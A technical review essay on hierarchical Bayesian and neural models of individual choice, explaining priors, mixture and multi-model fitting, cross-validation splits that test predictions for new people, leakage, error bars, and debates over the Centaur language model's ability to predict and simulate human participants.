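No choice of prior is neutral in a small study. For an unbounded parameter, Ahn and colleagues use a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 5. They prefer it to a uniform prior because it tends to give sharper and more reasonable estimates. The half-Cauchy is nearly level between 0 and 1, however, so in this example it would give much the same answer as the flat prior. *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* (Xia, Master and colleagues, 2021) used uniform priors with fixed limits for both the group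 mean and the spread. This was reasonable because 264 people remained after exclusions. A researcher with five or ten people should repeat the analysis under several priors and report how much the predictions for new people change.

### When people come in types

A large sample gives a precise estimate of τ, but τ can be a misleading summary. Suppose half the population has a ρ of 0.5 and the other half has a ρ of 1.0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, and a hierarchical model with enough data will estimate both accurately. But the normal distribution it fits implies that about 38% of people have a ρ between 0.625 and 0.875, when nobody does.

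The mistake affects predictions for new people. With β at 0.5, someone from this population who gambles on the original question will gamble again with probability 0.83, and someone who takes the sure amount will gamble next time with probability 0.35. The bell curve gives 0.72 and 0.43. Both are too close to 0.5 because the curve still assigns probability to people in the middle.

Shrinkage also pulls both types towards a middle value that nobody has. The bell-shaped model moves a person's own estimate of 0.5 to 0.60 if its standard error is 0.2, but only to 0.51 if its standard error is 0.05. Long records from each person reduce the standard error, which makes the two types visible again.

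A bell curve can also be wrong in its tails, where it may imply that some people like things that nobody likes. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025), which models how people choose between COVID-19 vaccines, avoids this by giving the coefficients for side effects, waiting time and fees distributions that allow only negative values. It uses bell-shaped distributions for some other coefficients.

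Smaller departures from the bell shape may do little harm. Piray and colleagues simulated 20 people at a time from a mildly skewed distribution with a mean of zero and tested whether the mean differed from zero. Their test, designed for hierarchical estimates, gave false positives 7.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 50 people the rate was 5.5%.

A hierarchical model can easily accommodate known groups by giving each its own population distribution, as the anxiety study did for people with high and low anxiety. The basic form of Xia and colleagues' model has one distribution for all participants, who were between 8 and 30 years old. Such a model shrinks the youngest children's parameter estimates towards an average that includes adults, so it will tend to understate differences between ages unless the mean can change with age.

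If researchers don't know the groups in advance, they can fit a finite mixture model. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) uses one to estimate what share of its participants belongs to each preference type. The model has K types, each with its own parameters θ_k and a population share π_k, and the shares add up to 1. The probability of one person's choices is then

π_1 × P(choices | θ_1) + … + π_K × P(choices | θ_K)

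In the example, a person whose own estimate of ρ is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2, has a 96% chance of belonging to the more risk-averse type. Averaging over the types, weighted by their probabilities, puts the person's ρ at 0.52. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) contrasts this soft assignment with hard assignment, which gives each person their most likely type and would put ρ at 0.50 here. Hard assignment ignores the 4% chance that the person belongs to another type, and it loses more information when people's records are short.

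However, a good fit doesn't prove that the types exist. With enough people and enough types, a mixture can approximate any population distribution, and *Who is More Bayesian* uses one for that purpose. Three fitted types may be an approximation of one smooth, skewed distribution. The distinction may not matter much for predicting new people, but it does matter if a researcher wants to claim that there are three kinds of people.

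### People who follow different models

People may also differ in the formula that describes them. A conventional hierarchical model fits each candidate formula to everyone, so people who follow a different one distort the population distribution. Piray and colleagues' method, hierarchical Bayesian inference (HBI), adds a further level to the model and estimates the parameters together with the probability that each formula describes each person. It then weights people by those probabilities, so someone with a 0.9 probability of following a formula counts nine times as much towards its group mean as someone with a probability of 0.1.

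One test of hierarchical Bayesian inference (HBI) used simulated people who learned by trial and error which of two actions paid more. Ten learned at a constant rate and 30 at a rate that declined over time, and the simulation was run 20 times. HBI identified the right model for about 90% of people, and its wrong identifications usually had low confidence.

A harder test simulated 10 people with one learning rate and 30 with two, one for outcomes that were better than expected and one for outcomes that were worse. HBI identified the correct model for 95% of people. Fitting each person separately failed to identify the more common model in 75% of simulations. Allowing a second learning rate adds 40 free parameters when each of the 40 people is fitted separately, and the comparison penalises the two-rate model for all of them. In a hierarchical model the 40 values share a distribution, so the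 penalty is smaller.

The conventional hierarchical model chose between models by adding up the evidence from everyone, so a few extreme people could decide the result. Adding one to three copies of an outlier, whose data favoured the less common model about four times as strongly as average, severely affected its choice but not HBI's. The conventional model also overestimated the learning rate of the 10 simpler learners, because the other 30 had higher rates and counted equally towards the group mean. Piray and colleagues chose the rates to create this difficulty, and they say HBI's advantage might be smaller with less challenging values.

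All of these simulated people followed one of the candidate models. Real people may follow none of them, in which case a high probability only means that one candidate is less wrong than the others. The tests on real data give some reassurance. In a two-stage learning task with 31 people, HBI assigned some to a strategy that combines two ways of valuing an action and others to a strategy that uses only one. The first group responded more slowly, as expected if combining values takes time, even though HBI had not used response times to assign people to strategies. In another task, the model with two learning rates was more common among 31 people with Parkinson's disease than among 20 without it. The patients were all taking their medication, so either the disease or the drug could explain the difference. Neither result involved predicting the choices of new people.

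Allowing several models also worsens the shortage of people. If only 10 of 40 participants follow a model, the study has about 10 people's worth of information on how that model's parameters vary. If the estimated standard deviation of a parameter is 0.2, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would be 0.14 to 0.37.

The problem also occurs in data from real people. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) searched for a formula to describe how 73 people valued payoffs to themselves and to others. The best single formula used the differences between options in each person's payoff and in inequality. When the analysis allowed a second formula, it described 37 of the 73 people better than the first. The first formula still captured most of the explainable structure, so the improvement for these people was real but limited. For a new person from the same population, either formula would be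 about equally likely to fit better.

### Neural networks

Some recent work keeps the hierarchical or cognitive model and uses neural networks to estimate it faster. Markov chain Monte Carlo has to start again for every dataset. In amortised inference, researchers train a network on many simulated datasets with known parameters, and it then estimates the parameters of a real dataset almost instantly. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) applies this to multilevel models, the family that includes the two-level model above.

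However, a network trained for one study design does not work for others. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, address this for the drift diffusion model, which explains choices and response times by evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold. They split the data into small pieces with the same structure, use one network to analyse every piece, and then combine the results. This makes estimation faster, but it does not reduce the uncertainty in an estimate of τ from five people.

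Other researchers replace the formula. A small cognitive model may treat as noise any pattern it has no parameter for. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) looked for such patterns in the Horizon Task, which measures how people trade off trying an unfamiliar option against using one they know. The standard model had a pseudo-R² of 0.217, where 0 is no better than a null model and 1 is perfect. Seven neural networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The standard model typically gave a probability of about 0.58 to the choice a person made, and the best network gave about 0.65. So some of what looks like a low β may be a pattern that the formula leaves out.

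Networks can also learn how people differ instead of relying on parameters a researcher chose. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) reports that machine-learning models predicted better with learned descriptions of individuals than without them. The models with these descriptions were only competitive with an established behavioural model, which suggests that a few well-chosen parameters already capture much of what distinguishes people in such experiments.

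*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) represents each person with a four-number code and examines how much of the model that code should control. At the most restrictive level, the code controls nothing and everyone gets the same prediction, which is complete pooling. At the next level, people can weight the same features differently but must agree on whether each feature counts for or against. At the most permissive level, people can differ on individual items in ways that no shared feature explains. Training starts close to a model without individual differences, much as shrinkage starts from the group mean. But a network trained on 40 people has only 40 codes from which to learn how codes vary.

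A language model can do something similar without an explicit code. Asano and colleagues gave their model, Cross-Centaur, a participant's choices in one task and then examined its internal states. When they added a description of a card task, those states separated participants more clearly by how much risk they took with the cards, although the model had not been given any of their choices in that task. This resembles the way a hierarchical model updates its prediction for a newcomer, except that the evidence comes from a different task.

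## How cross-validation tests new people

A hierarchical model can always predict a new person's decisions, but the predictions will be poor if its estimate of the population distribution is poor. Cross-validation is the usual check. The analyst splits the data into parts, called folds, fits the model to all but one and scores its predictions of the one left out, then repeats this until each fold has been left out once.

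### What each split can show

The analyst chooses what each fold contains, and this choice determines which claim the score supports. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the split should imitate how people will use the model. The test should hold out whole patients if doctors want to diagnose new patients, or known patients' later records if doctors want to follow patients they already have. The same reasoning gives five common splits for decision models.

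| Held-out data | Claim that a good score supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Choices picked at random | The model predicts other choices by the same people in the same sessions | Changes over time, new people |
| Each person's later choices | The model predicts what the same people do next | New people |
| Whole people | The model predicts other people recruited in the same way, in the same tasks | New tasks, other populations |
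| Whole tasks | The model predicts choices in similar new tasks | New people, if the same people did several tasks |
| Whole sites or countries | The model predicts people at other sites like those in the data | Sites unlike any in the data |

When cross-validation holds out whole sites, the effective sample size is the number of sites, so a study of four countries has only four tests, however many people it recruited. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) cites two brain-imaging studies with many sites in which predictions were as accurate for new sites as for new people at the same site.

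### Leave-one-subject-out

Leave-one-subject-out cross-validation makes each person a fold. For a hierarchical model of m people, it works like this:

1. Leave out person j and fit the model to the other m − 1 people. Markov chain Monte Carlo then supplies thousands of plausible values of φ, which stands for the parameters of the population distribution, such as μ and τ.
2. For each φ, draw a ρ and a β from the population distribution that φ describes.
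3. For each pair of ρ and β, multiply together the probabilities of all the choices that person j made.
4. Average these products over all the pairs and take the logarithm. This is person j's score.
5. Put person j back, leave out the next person, and average the m scores at the end.

In symbols, with θ for the pair of ρ and β, y_j for person j's choices and y_−j for everyone else's,

score_j = log ∫∫ P(y_j | θ) × p(θ | φ) × p(φ | y_−j) dθ dφ

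Person j's choices appear only in the first factor, so they don't affect the prediction. If people made different numbers of choices, dividing each person's score by the number of choices that person made makes the scores comparable.

The averaging in step 4 can be inaccurate when person j made hundreds of choices. Only the few draws that resemble the person give those choices a non-negligible probability, so the average depends heavily on how many such draws were sampled. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) instead uses adaptive quadrature, which evaluates the integral at a small number of points placed where they contribute most.

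### Conditional and marginal scores

An analyst could also score a person with parameters estimated from that person's own choices. Merkle and colleagues call this the conditional likelihood, because it takes the person's parameters as given. Averaging over the population distribution, as in the steps above, gives the marginal likelihood. The conditional likelihood is suited to predicting more choices by people in the data, and the marginal likelihood to predicting the choices of new people.

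The two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose someone has a ρ of 0.5 and gambles 34% of the time on the original question, a sure 40 against an even chance of 100. With their own parameters, the model's average log-likelihood per choice is −0.64. The population distribution used earlier (μ = 0.8, τ = 0.2, with β fixed at 0.5) predicts that a new person gambles 65% of the time, which gives −0.84 for this person. Predicting 50% gives −0.69. The model therefore predicts this person's choices better than chance only if it has data on them.

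Scoring all of a person's choices together, as step 3 does, narrows this gap. The probability of the whole record is the probability of the first choice, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so the score includes what the model learns about the person from their earlier choices. For someone who gambles twice, the joint probability is 0.65 × 0.75, or 0.49, whereas scoring the choices separately gives 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. If the person with a ρ of 0.5 answers the question 100 times and gambles 34 times, the joint score averages −0.65 per choice, almost as good as with their own parameters. A researcher who wants to know how well the model predicts people whose choices it hasn't seen should therefore also report the score for choices taken one at a time.

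Many researchers don't run cross-validation at all. They use a criterion that estimates predictive accuracy from a single fit, and the same distinction applies there. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) takes the model's fit to the data and subtracts a penalty for flexibility:

WAIC = −2 × Σ [log(mean of P) − variance of log P]

P is the probability of one data point, and the mean and variance are taken over the posterior. Lower values are better. WAIC approximates leaving out single choices if each data point is one choice and P uses the person's own parameters. To approximate leaving out whole people, each data point must be a person's whole record and P must be the marginal likelihood. PSIS-LOO, a newer method that approximates leave-one-out cross-validation, has the same two versions. Computing either criterion choice by choice with each person's own parameters therefore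 estimates how well the model predicts further choices by the same people.

Users of BUGS, JAGS and Stan, three common programs for Bayesian models, typically get the conditional version. Merkle and colleagues recommend the marginal version as the default and find that researchers are often unaware of the difference.

Choosing a marginal or a conditional criterion can reverse a conclusion. Merkle and colleagues reanalysed test scores from 295 Dutch students with nine versions of a model, which differed in how much they let the parameters vary between groups of students. They compared the versions using an older measure, the deviance information criterion. The two versions that ranked best on its marginal form ranked worst on its conditional form.

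They also examined a well-known dataset on eight coaching programmes for the SAT, an American university entrance test, with one estimated effect per programme. After multiplying the effects by four, they obtained 86.0 from leave-one-out cross-validation, 85.5 from marginal WAIC and 68.7 from conditional WAIC. The conditional figure made the model look much better than it was. Leaving out a programme's only observation leaves no data from that programme to estimate its own parameter, so the conditional version has no clear justification. The same problem arises in a study with one choice per person.

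### Avoiding the refits

Cross-validation is slow because every fold needs a new fit. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) points out that naively leaving out one observation at a time takes as many fits as there are observations. For 50 people making 120 choices each, that is 6,000 fits, while leaving out one person at a time takes 50.

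Importance sampling avoids this by reusing the draws from one fit to all the data. To imitate a fit without choice i, it gives each draw a weight of 1/P(y_i | draw). Draws that give choice i a high probability get less weight, because including that choice in the fit made them more common. A few draws can get nearly all the weight, so PSIS-LOO (Pareto-smoothed importance sampling) smooths the largest weights and reports a diagnostic called Pareto k. Values above 0.7 mean the approximation is unreliable.

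*Deciding Between Competing Theories*, an online textbook chapter, tries this on 50 simulated agents who play 120 rounds of a game and tend to follow their opponent's past choices. Only 6 of the 6,000 values of k reached 0.7 for single choices, but 38 of the 50 values exceeded it when whole agents were removed in the same way.

This failure more likely comes from using conditional likelihoods than from a large change in the population estimates, which is the chapter's explanation. Removing one agent in 50 should barely change those estimates. Without an agent's choices, that agent's parameters could lie anywhere in the population distribution, but the existing draws cover only the small region consistent with those choices. Using the marginal likelihood should help, because it integrates out the agent's parameters before the weighting, but it requires computing an integral for every person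 and every draw.

The chapter instead refits the model five times, leaving out ten agents each time. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) notes that running such refits in parallel saves a lot of time with enough computers. The developers of Centaur used a single split that held out a tenth of the participants, which takes even less computation.

In the simulation, the total log-likelihood was −3,700.3 for held-out choices by known agents and −3,773.2 for new agents, with each choice scored separately. The model typically gave the agent's actual choice a probability of 0.540 for known agents, which fell only to 0.533 for new ones. A rival model, in which each agent has a fixed bias, was about 302 points worse for new agents, with a standard error of 22. Both tests favoured the same model here, but the simulated agents did not differ much from one another.

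Another option is to speed up estimation with variational Bayes, as Dao, Gunawan and colleagues (2021) do in *Efficient Selection Between Hierarchical Cognitive Models*. This method approximates the posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to match it as closely as possible. Fitting a model of choices and response times to data from 19 people took them under 5 minutes, compared with about 2 hours for an exact method. Later folds take even less time because they start from the first fold's answer. The approximation gets the average parameter values about right but understates the uncertainty around them.

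Dao and colleagues used this speed to compare 256 models. However, their folds divide each participant's choices, so the comparison shows which model best predicts further choices by the same people. The same software could hold out entire participants, but researchers would need to check whether the understated uncertainty makes predictions for new people too confident.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test data is used to fit the model. If researchers want to predict new people, splitting a person's records between the training and test data is leakage, because a flexible model can learn to identify that person.

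In an example from Saeb and colleagues, two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. If the analyst splits the records at random, a program can match a speed of 0.4 to the same person's other records and classify it as healthy, and it will be right every time. If the analyst holds out whole people, the slower healthy person looks like a patient and the faster patient looks healthy, so accuracy drops to about half.

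Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect in real data. A program used phone sensor recordings from 30 people to identify whether they were sitting, standing, lying down, walking or using stairs. With a random split of the records, its error rate was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. With whole people held out, it was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with 30. In a simulation where they knew the true error for new people, holding out whole people gave a close estimate of it, while splitting records greatly underestimated it. Making the simulated people more different from one another sharply raised the error for new people but, with few subjects, did not raise the error measured by splitting records.

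Many published studies have this problem. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes, and 28 had split their data by record. Among papers that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for splits by record and 13.0% for splits by person. The papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is in the direction expected from the experiments. Other researchers cited the two kinds of paper about equally often.

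In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debate how much holding out whole people helps. Little objects that it does not remove confounds, which are irrelevant differences that happen to accompany the outcome. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than all the patients, a program can diagnose by age and still do well on held-out people. The objection is right, and leaving out people one at a time does not correct for an unrepresentative sample either.

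Little also argues that holding out a person makes the test data differ systematically from the training data, so the score understates what the model could do. That would be a problem if the model were going to be used on the same people again, but new people will differ from the training sample in just this way, so the lower score is the relevant one for them. The score does slightly underestimate the performance of a model fitted to all m people, because each fit uses only m − 1. The fall in error from 27% to 9% as Saeb and colleagues added people suggests that this underestimate could be considerable in very small samples. Little suggests running both splits, because a large gap between their scores is a sign that the model is identifying individuals.

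Even a careful split can leave the same person in both the training and test data. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared models of how people play one-off two-player games. They pooled ten earlier studies, with 142 games and 13,863 recorded moves, and divided the games into ten folds. An earlier version of the work divided the individual moves instead, and they explain that dividing by game protects better against overfitting. They also note that a subject who played several games can have moves in several folds.

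Their scores therefore test predictions for new games but do not separately test predictions for new people. The overlap in subjects probably did little harm, because their models have one set of parameters for everyone and cannot tailor predictions to a returning subject. It would inflate the scores of a hierarchical model much more, because such a model keeps estimates for each person. The same is true of a reward model that adapts to individual labellers, unless each labeller's judgements all stay in one fold.

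### How uncertain the score is

Suppose leave-one-subject-out cross-validation is run on 12 people, and their average log-likelihoods per choice have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the mean across people is 0.10/√12, or about 0.03, so a 95% interval extends about 0.06 either side. A mean of −0.64 would not be statistically distinguishable from −0.69, the score for guessing at random between two options.

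Even a standard error of 0.03 is too low, because the formula assumes that the 12 scores are independent. Any two of the 12 training sets share 10 of their 11 people. One unusual person influences 11 of the 12 fits and can push many of the scores in the same direction. Varoquaux cites Bengio and Grandvalet's result that estimates of the variance across folds are too low for this reason. In his own simulations, the usual formulas gave intervals at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. If the same factor applied to the 12 people, the standard error would be about 0.04.

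Varoquaux also gives rough error bars for programs that sort cases into two categories. Cross-validated accuracy is typically within 15 percentage points of the true accuracy with 30 cases, 10 points with 100, 6 points with 300 and 3 points with 1,000. Even a flawless test on 100 independent cases would be off by up to about 7 points by chance. The median sample size in the 642 brain-imaging studies he tallied was 89.

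These figures don't apply directly to decision models, because a log-likelihood averaged over many choices carries more information than a single right or wrong answer. But a researcher making claims about new people should count each person as one case, and few laboratory studies of choice have 300 participants.

Repeating the cross-validation with different random folds does not solve the problem, because every run uses the same games and subjects. Wright and Leyton-Brown ran theirs ten times and calculated confidence intervals from the variation between runs. Most of the intervals were too narrow to see on their graph. Such intervals measure how much the score depends on the random division of the data, but not how much it would change with new games and subjects.

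Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, because people who are hard for one model to predict tend to be hard for the other. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 12 people, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. The differences between the models' scores then have a standard deviation of only about 0.045, so the mean difference has a standard error of about 0.013. Twelve people might therefore be enough to show fairly clearly that one model predicts better than another, but not enough to show how well either would predict new people.

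In the debate with Little, Varoquaux advises against leaving out one case at a time. He prefers to draw test sets of 10% to 20% of the data repeatedly at random, which made the error bars slightly narrower in his simulations. With 12 people, this would mean leaving out two at a time, which can be done in 66 ways. But each fit would then have only ten people from whom to estimate the population distribution, and for a hierarchical model that loss could outweigh the benefit of narrower error bars.

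### Choosing a model without spoiling the test

Researchers often use cross-validation to choose among several models or settings and then report the best score. That score is too favourable, for the same reason that Barreto and colleagues' guarantee is looser for a model picked from many candidates.

Varoquaux shows how large the effect can be. He took brain recordings of a person looking at faces and places and reversed the labels in every second session, so that no method should have scored above 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, they scored between 44% and 52%. The best variant scored 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. A researcher who reported only the best variant would therefore have reported a false finding.

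Nested cross-validation prevents this by choosing the model within the training data. An outer loop leaves out one person at a time, and an inner loop runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining people to pick the best model. The analyst then refits that model to all the remaining people and scores it on the person left out, whose data played no part in the choice. The chosen model may differ depending on who is left out, so the final score measures the whole procedure of choosing and fitting rather than any one model.

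The number of fits grows quickly. With 12 people and three candidate formulas, each round of the outer loop takes 3 × 11 fits to select a formula and one more for the selected formula, so the 12 rounds take 408 fits. Saeb and colleagues recommend making such choices within the training data, and add that researchers very often choose settings by minimising the error over the whole dataset.

### New people and new questions together

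Holding out people tests a model on strangers who answer the same questions. To test how well a model predicts strangers' answers to new questions, a researcher has to hold out people and questions at once. Schütt and colleagues do this for models of brain activity, with images in place of questions, and the method works for choices too. If 12 people each answer the same 20 questions about gambles, the analyst might hold out 3 people and 5 questions. The analyst then fits the model to the other 9 people's answers to the other 15 questions (135 answers) and tests it on the 15 answers that the held-out people gave to the held-out questions. The remaining 90 answers go unused in that round because each involves a held-out person or a held-out question, but not both.

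The error bars then have to account for sampling both people and questions. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary if researchers repeated a study. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing one, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result each time. A two-factor bootstrap resamples both people and questions. During cross-validation, the analyst must keep all copies of a person or question in the same fold to prevent leakage.

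Schütt and colleagues discovered that the obvious version of this method overestimates the variance. As before, the true variance divides into parts due to people, questions and noise. Resampling people alone captures the people's part but also picks up the noise, because each person's data contain some. Resampling questions alone picks up the noise as well. Resampling both at once counts it three times:

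people only: V_people + V_noise

questions only: V_questions + V_noise

both together: V_people + V_questions + 3 × V_noise

The correction combines the three bootstraps so that the surplus cancels:

corrected variance = 2 × (people only + questions only) − both together

For example, if the three parts are 4, 3 and 2, the true variance is 9. The three bootstraps give 6, 5 and 13, and the correction gives 2 × (6 + 5) − 13 = 9. With real data, each bootstrap is an estimate, so the formula can produce values that are far too low or even negative. Schütt and colleagues therefore keep the result between the larger single-factor estimate and the uncorrected estimate.

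An uncorrected two-factor bootstrap overestimates the variance, so its main drawback is that it misses real differences between models. A bootstrap over people alone underestimates the variance, giving 6 in the example when the true value is 9.

For hierarchical models, the main obstacle is computing time. Running the three bootstraps with 1,000 resamples each and five folds per resample takes 15,000 fits. Dao and colleagues' exact method took 2 hours to fit 19 people, and at that speed a single computer would need more than three years. At 5 minutes a fit, it would need about 52 days.

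## What laboratory studies of choice found

In laboratory studies, fitted models can predict the same people's later choices and, with enough training data, new people's choices in familiar tasks. The models' predictions get worse when the task changes, partly because a parameter estimated in one task often reflects how a person handled that task rather than a lasting trait.

### The same people two weeks later

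Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy adults on two tasks, then again two weeks later. One task was a four-armed bandit, in which participants chose repeatedly among four options. Each choice could bring a win, a loss, both or neither. The chances of winning and losing drifted over the 200 choices, so participants had to keep learning from the results.

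The model of this task includes learning rates, which set how far each outcome changes a person's estimate of an option's value. If the current value is V and the option pays r, a learning rate of α changes the value like this:

new value = V + α × (r − V)

If an option valued at 0.5 pays 1, a learning rate of 0.2 raises its value to 0.6, and a learning rate of 0.8 raises it to 0.9. The model has separate learning rates for wins and losses, two parameters for how strongly the person reacts to each, and one for random responses.

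The researchers used each person's parameters from the first session to calculate the probability the model gave to that person's choices in the second. The average was 42%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then repeated the calculation, first replacing the person's parameters with those of each other participant in turn and averaging the results, then replacing them with the group mean from the first session's hierarchical model. People's own parameters did better than the other participants' (p = 0.003) but not detectably better than the group mean (p = 0.30).

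The group mean is a harder baseline to beat than another person's value. Suppose people's true values of a parameter have a variance of 0.04. Using the group mean for everyone gives an expected squared error of 0.04. Using the true value of another person, picked at random, gives 0.08, because both people differ from the mean. An individual estimate with an expected squared error of 0.06 would be better than the other person's value but worse than the group mean. So the bandit estimates contained some information about each person, but perhaps too little to improve on the group mean. If so, the model would predict a newcomer's choices about as well as those of someone who had already made 200 choices.

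A p-value of 0.30 doesn't show that the two sets of predictions were equally good. Shrinkage had already pulled the individual estimates towards the group mean, which left a smaller difference to detect. Mkrtchian and colleagues suspect that the model fits this task less well, possibly because some participants were performing at chance.

In the second task, which was close to the running example, participants chose between a sure amount and a 50% gamble, and some gambles included losses. The parameters were an exponent like ρ, a sensitivity like β, and loss aversion (how much more a loss counts than an equal gain). First-session parameters gave second-session choices an average probability of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, and people's own parameters predicted their choices clearly better than both substitutes. The reliability of the exponent was 0.78, far above the 0.25 that Bagaïni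 and colleagues found for behavioural measures of risk preference in general.

The design probably helped the individual estimates. After a training phase, the experimenters set the offers near each person's own point of indifference, which Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest as a reason for the high reliability. Tailoring the offers also makes other people's parameters worse at predicting that person's choices. Someone with a ρ of 0.5 is indifferent between a 50% chance of 100 and a sure 25, while someone with a ρ of 0.8 would need a sure 42. If the first person's sure amounts range from 15 to 35, the second person's parameters favour the gamble every time and can't predict when the first person will refuse it. Individual estimates might have had a smaller advantage if everyone had seen the same offers.

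Average probability is also a poor score for comparing models because it favours overconfident predictions. For someone who gambles 60% of the time, predicting a 60% chance of gambling gives an average of 0.52, while predicting 100% gives 0.60. The log-likelihood of the second prediction would fall to minus infinity the first time the person took a sure amount.

### New people in familiar experiments

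A far larger study, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), tested predictions for new people. The researchers built a dataset called Psych-101 from text transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each participant's session became one document containing the instructions, the options, the person's choices and any feedback. The researchers then created a model called Centaur by further training (fine-tuning) Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices.

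In each experiment, they trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 standard cognitive and statistical models, each applied to the experiments it was suited to. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, so lower is better. Values are not comparable across rows because the number and form of the possible answers differ.

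| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, experiments in Psych-101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step learning task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new people in familiar experiments, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, while the cognitive models assigned about 0.57. Centaur predicted better in all but one experiment. That consistency is stronger evidence than the paper's significance tests, which treat 992,867 responses as independent even though they came from roughly 6,000 people.

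The comparison was uneven, though, because each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for everyone (complete pooling), while Centaur received all of a person's earlier choices in the session before predicting the next one. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from adapting to each person, which a pooled model can't do. A hierarchical model can also adapt, so a fairer comparison would use a hierarchical version of each cognitive model and update it after every choice.

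The held-out people also came from the same studies as the training people, so they had volunteered in the same way, read the same instructions and faced the same kinds of options. The score of 0.44 therefore applies to other volunteers for these experiments. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is strongly biased towards Western, educated and rich populations and lacks information on individual differences such as personality. They also split each experiment separately, and Psych-101 does not link one person's records across experiments. Someone who took part in two experiments could therefore be in the training data for one and the test data for the other, although this probably had little effect.

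The other three rows show some success with new tasks. In the two-step task, people learn which first choice tends to lead to a rewarding second one. Psych-101 included a version about spaceships, and the test used one about magic carpets. For the three-option bandit, the researchers took the cognitive model's parameters from a similar two-option task. That model's loss of 0.98 was only a little better than the 1.10 for guessing among three options. Psych-101 had no logical reasoning experiments, so the gain over Llama on that task shows that fine-tuning on other tasks helped.

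### Disputes about Centaur

Some critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy depends on the task it is given. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicted people best and changed its input in three ways. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to answer J every time, or deleted everything except the participant's string of choices. Centaur did worse after each change, but it still outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks after the first two changes, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding also cite *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, in which Centaur still far outperformed the cognitive models when its instructions lacked crucial information.

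Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their responses. They argue that a model that followed the task would predict no better than chance without the instructions. This standard seems too strict, because someone's earlier choices are evidence about their later ones. A good predictor should also disregard an instruction to answer J if the participant has been pressing other keys. The results do more to undermine the comparison with cognitive models. Those models were weak baselines if a string of key presses, with no description of the options, is enough to beat them on two tasks.

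Another dispute is whether Centaur can stand in for participants. Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a realistic sequence of choices. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two options, the better option changes halfway through, and the person switches once, soon afterwards. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. If the same model generated the choices, it would never switch.

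Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on three tasks, giving the model its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a task like the one above, Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but switched more realistically. The comparison was with a simulated learner, so this result shows only indirectly how far Centaur is from people.

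The other two tasks used data from people. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a standard learning model did, but its own choices did not show this difference. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did, and it made many more errors than people when it took the test itself.

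Binz and colleagues had reported more favourable simulations in their original paper. In the horizon task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, it used much the same mixture of learning strategies as the participants. A model can match people's average earnings while choosing unrealistically, so the two papers could both be right about earnings, but their findings on exploration are hard to reconcile. Misuse of the model probably does not explain the disagreement, since Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for advice on how to use and evaluate it. Until this is settled, Centaur's scores support using it to predict a person's next choice from their choices so far, but not to replace participants in a new experiment.

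### What choices in one task reveal about another

To train Cross-Centaur, Asano and colleagues collected data showing what the same person did in different experiments, which Psych-101 does not show. They sorted twelve tasks into four categories: bandits, trade-offs (for instance between risk and reward), structure (such as learning to classify shapes) and social decisions. They assigned each of the 601 participants all three tasks in each of two categories. The model received a transcript of a person's choices in one task, then predicted, one at a time, the same person's choices in a target task. They held out about a fifth of the participants for testing.

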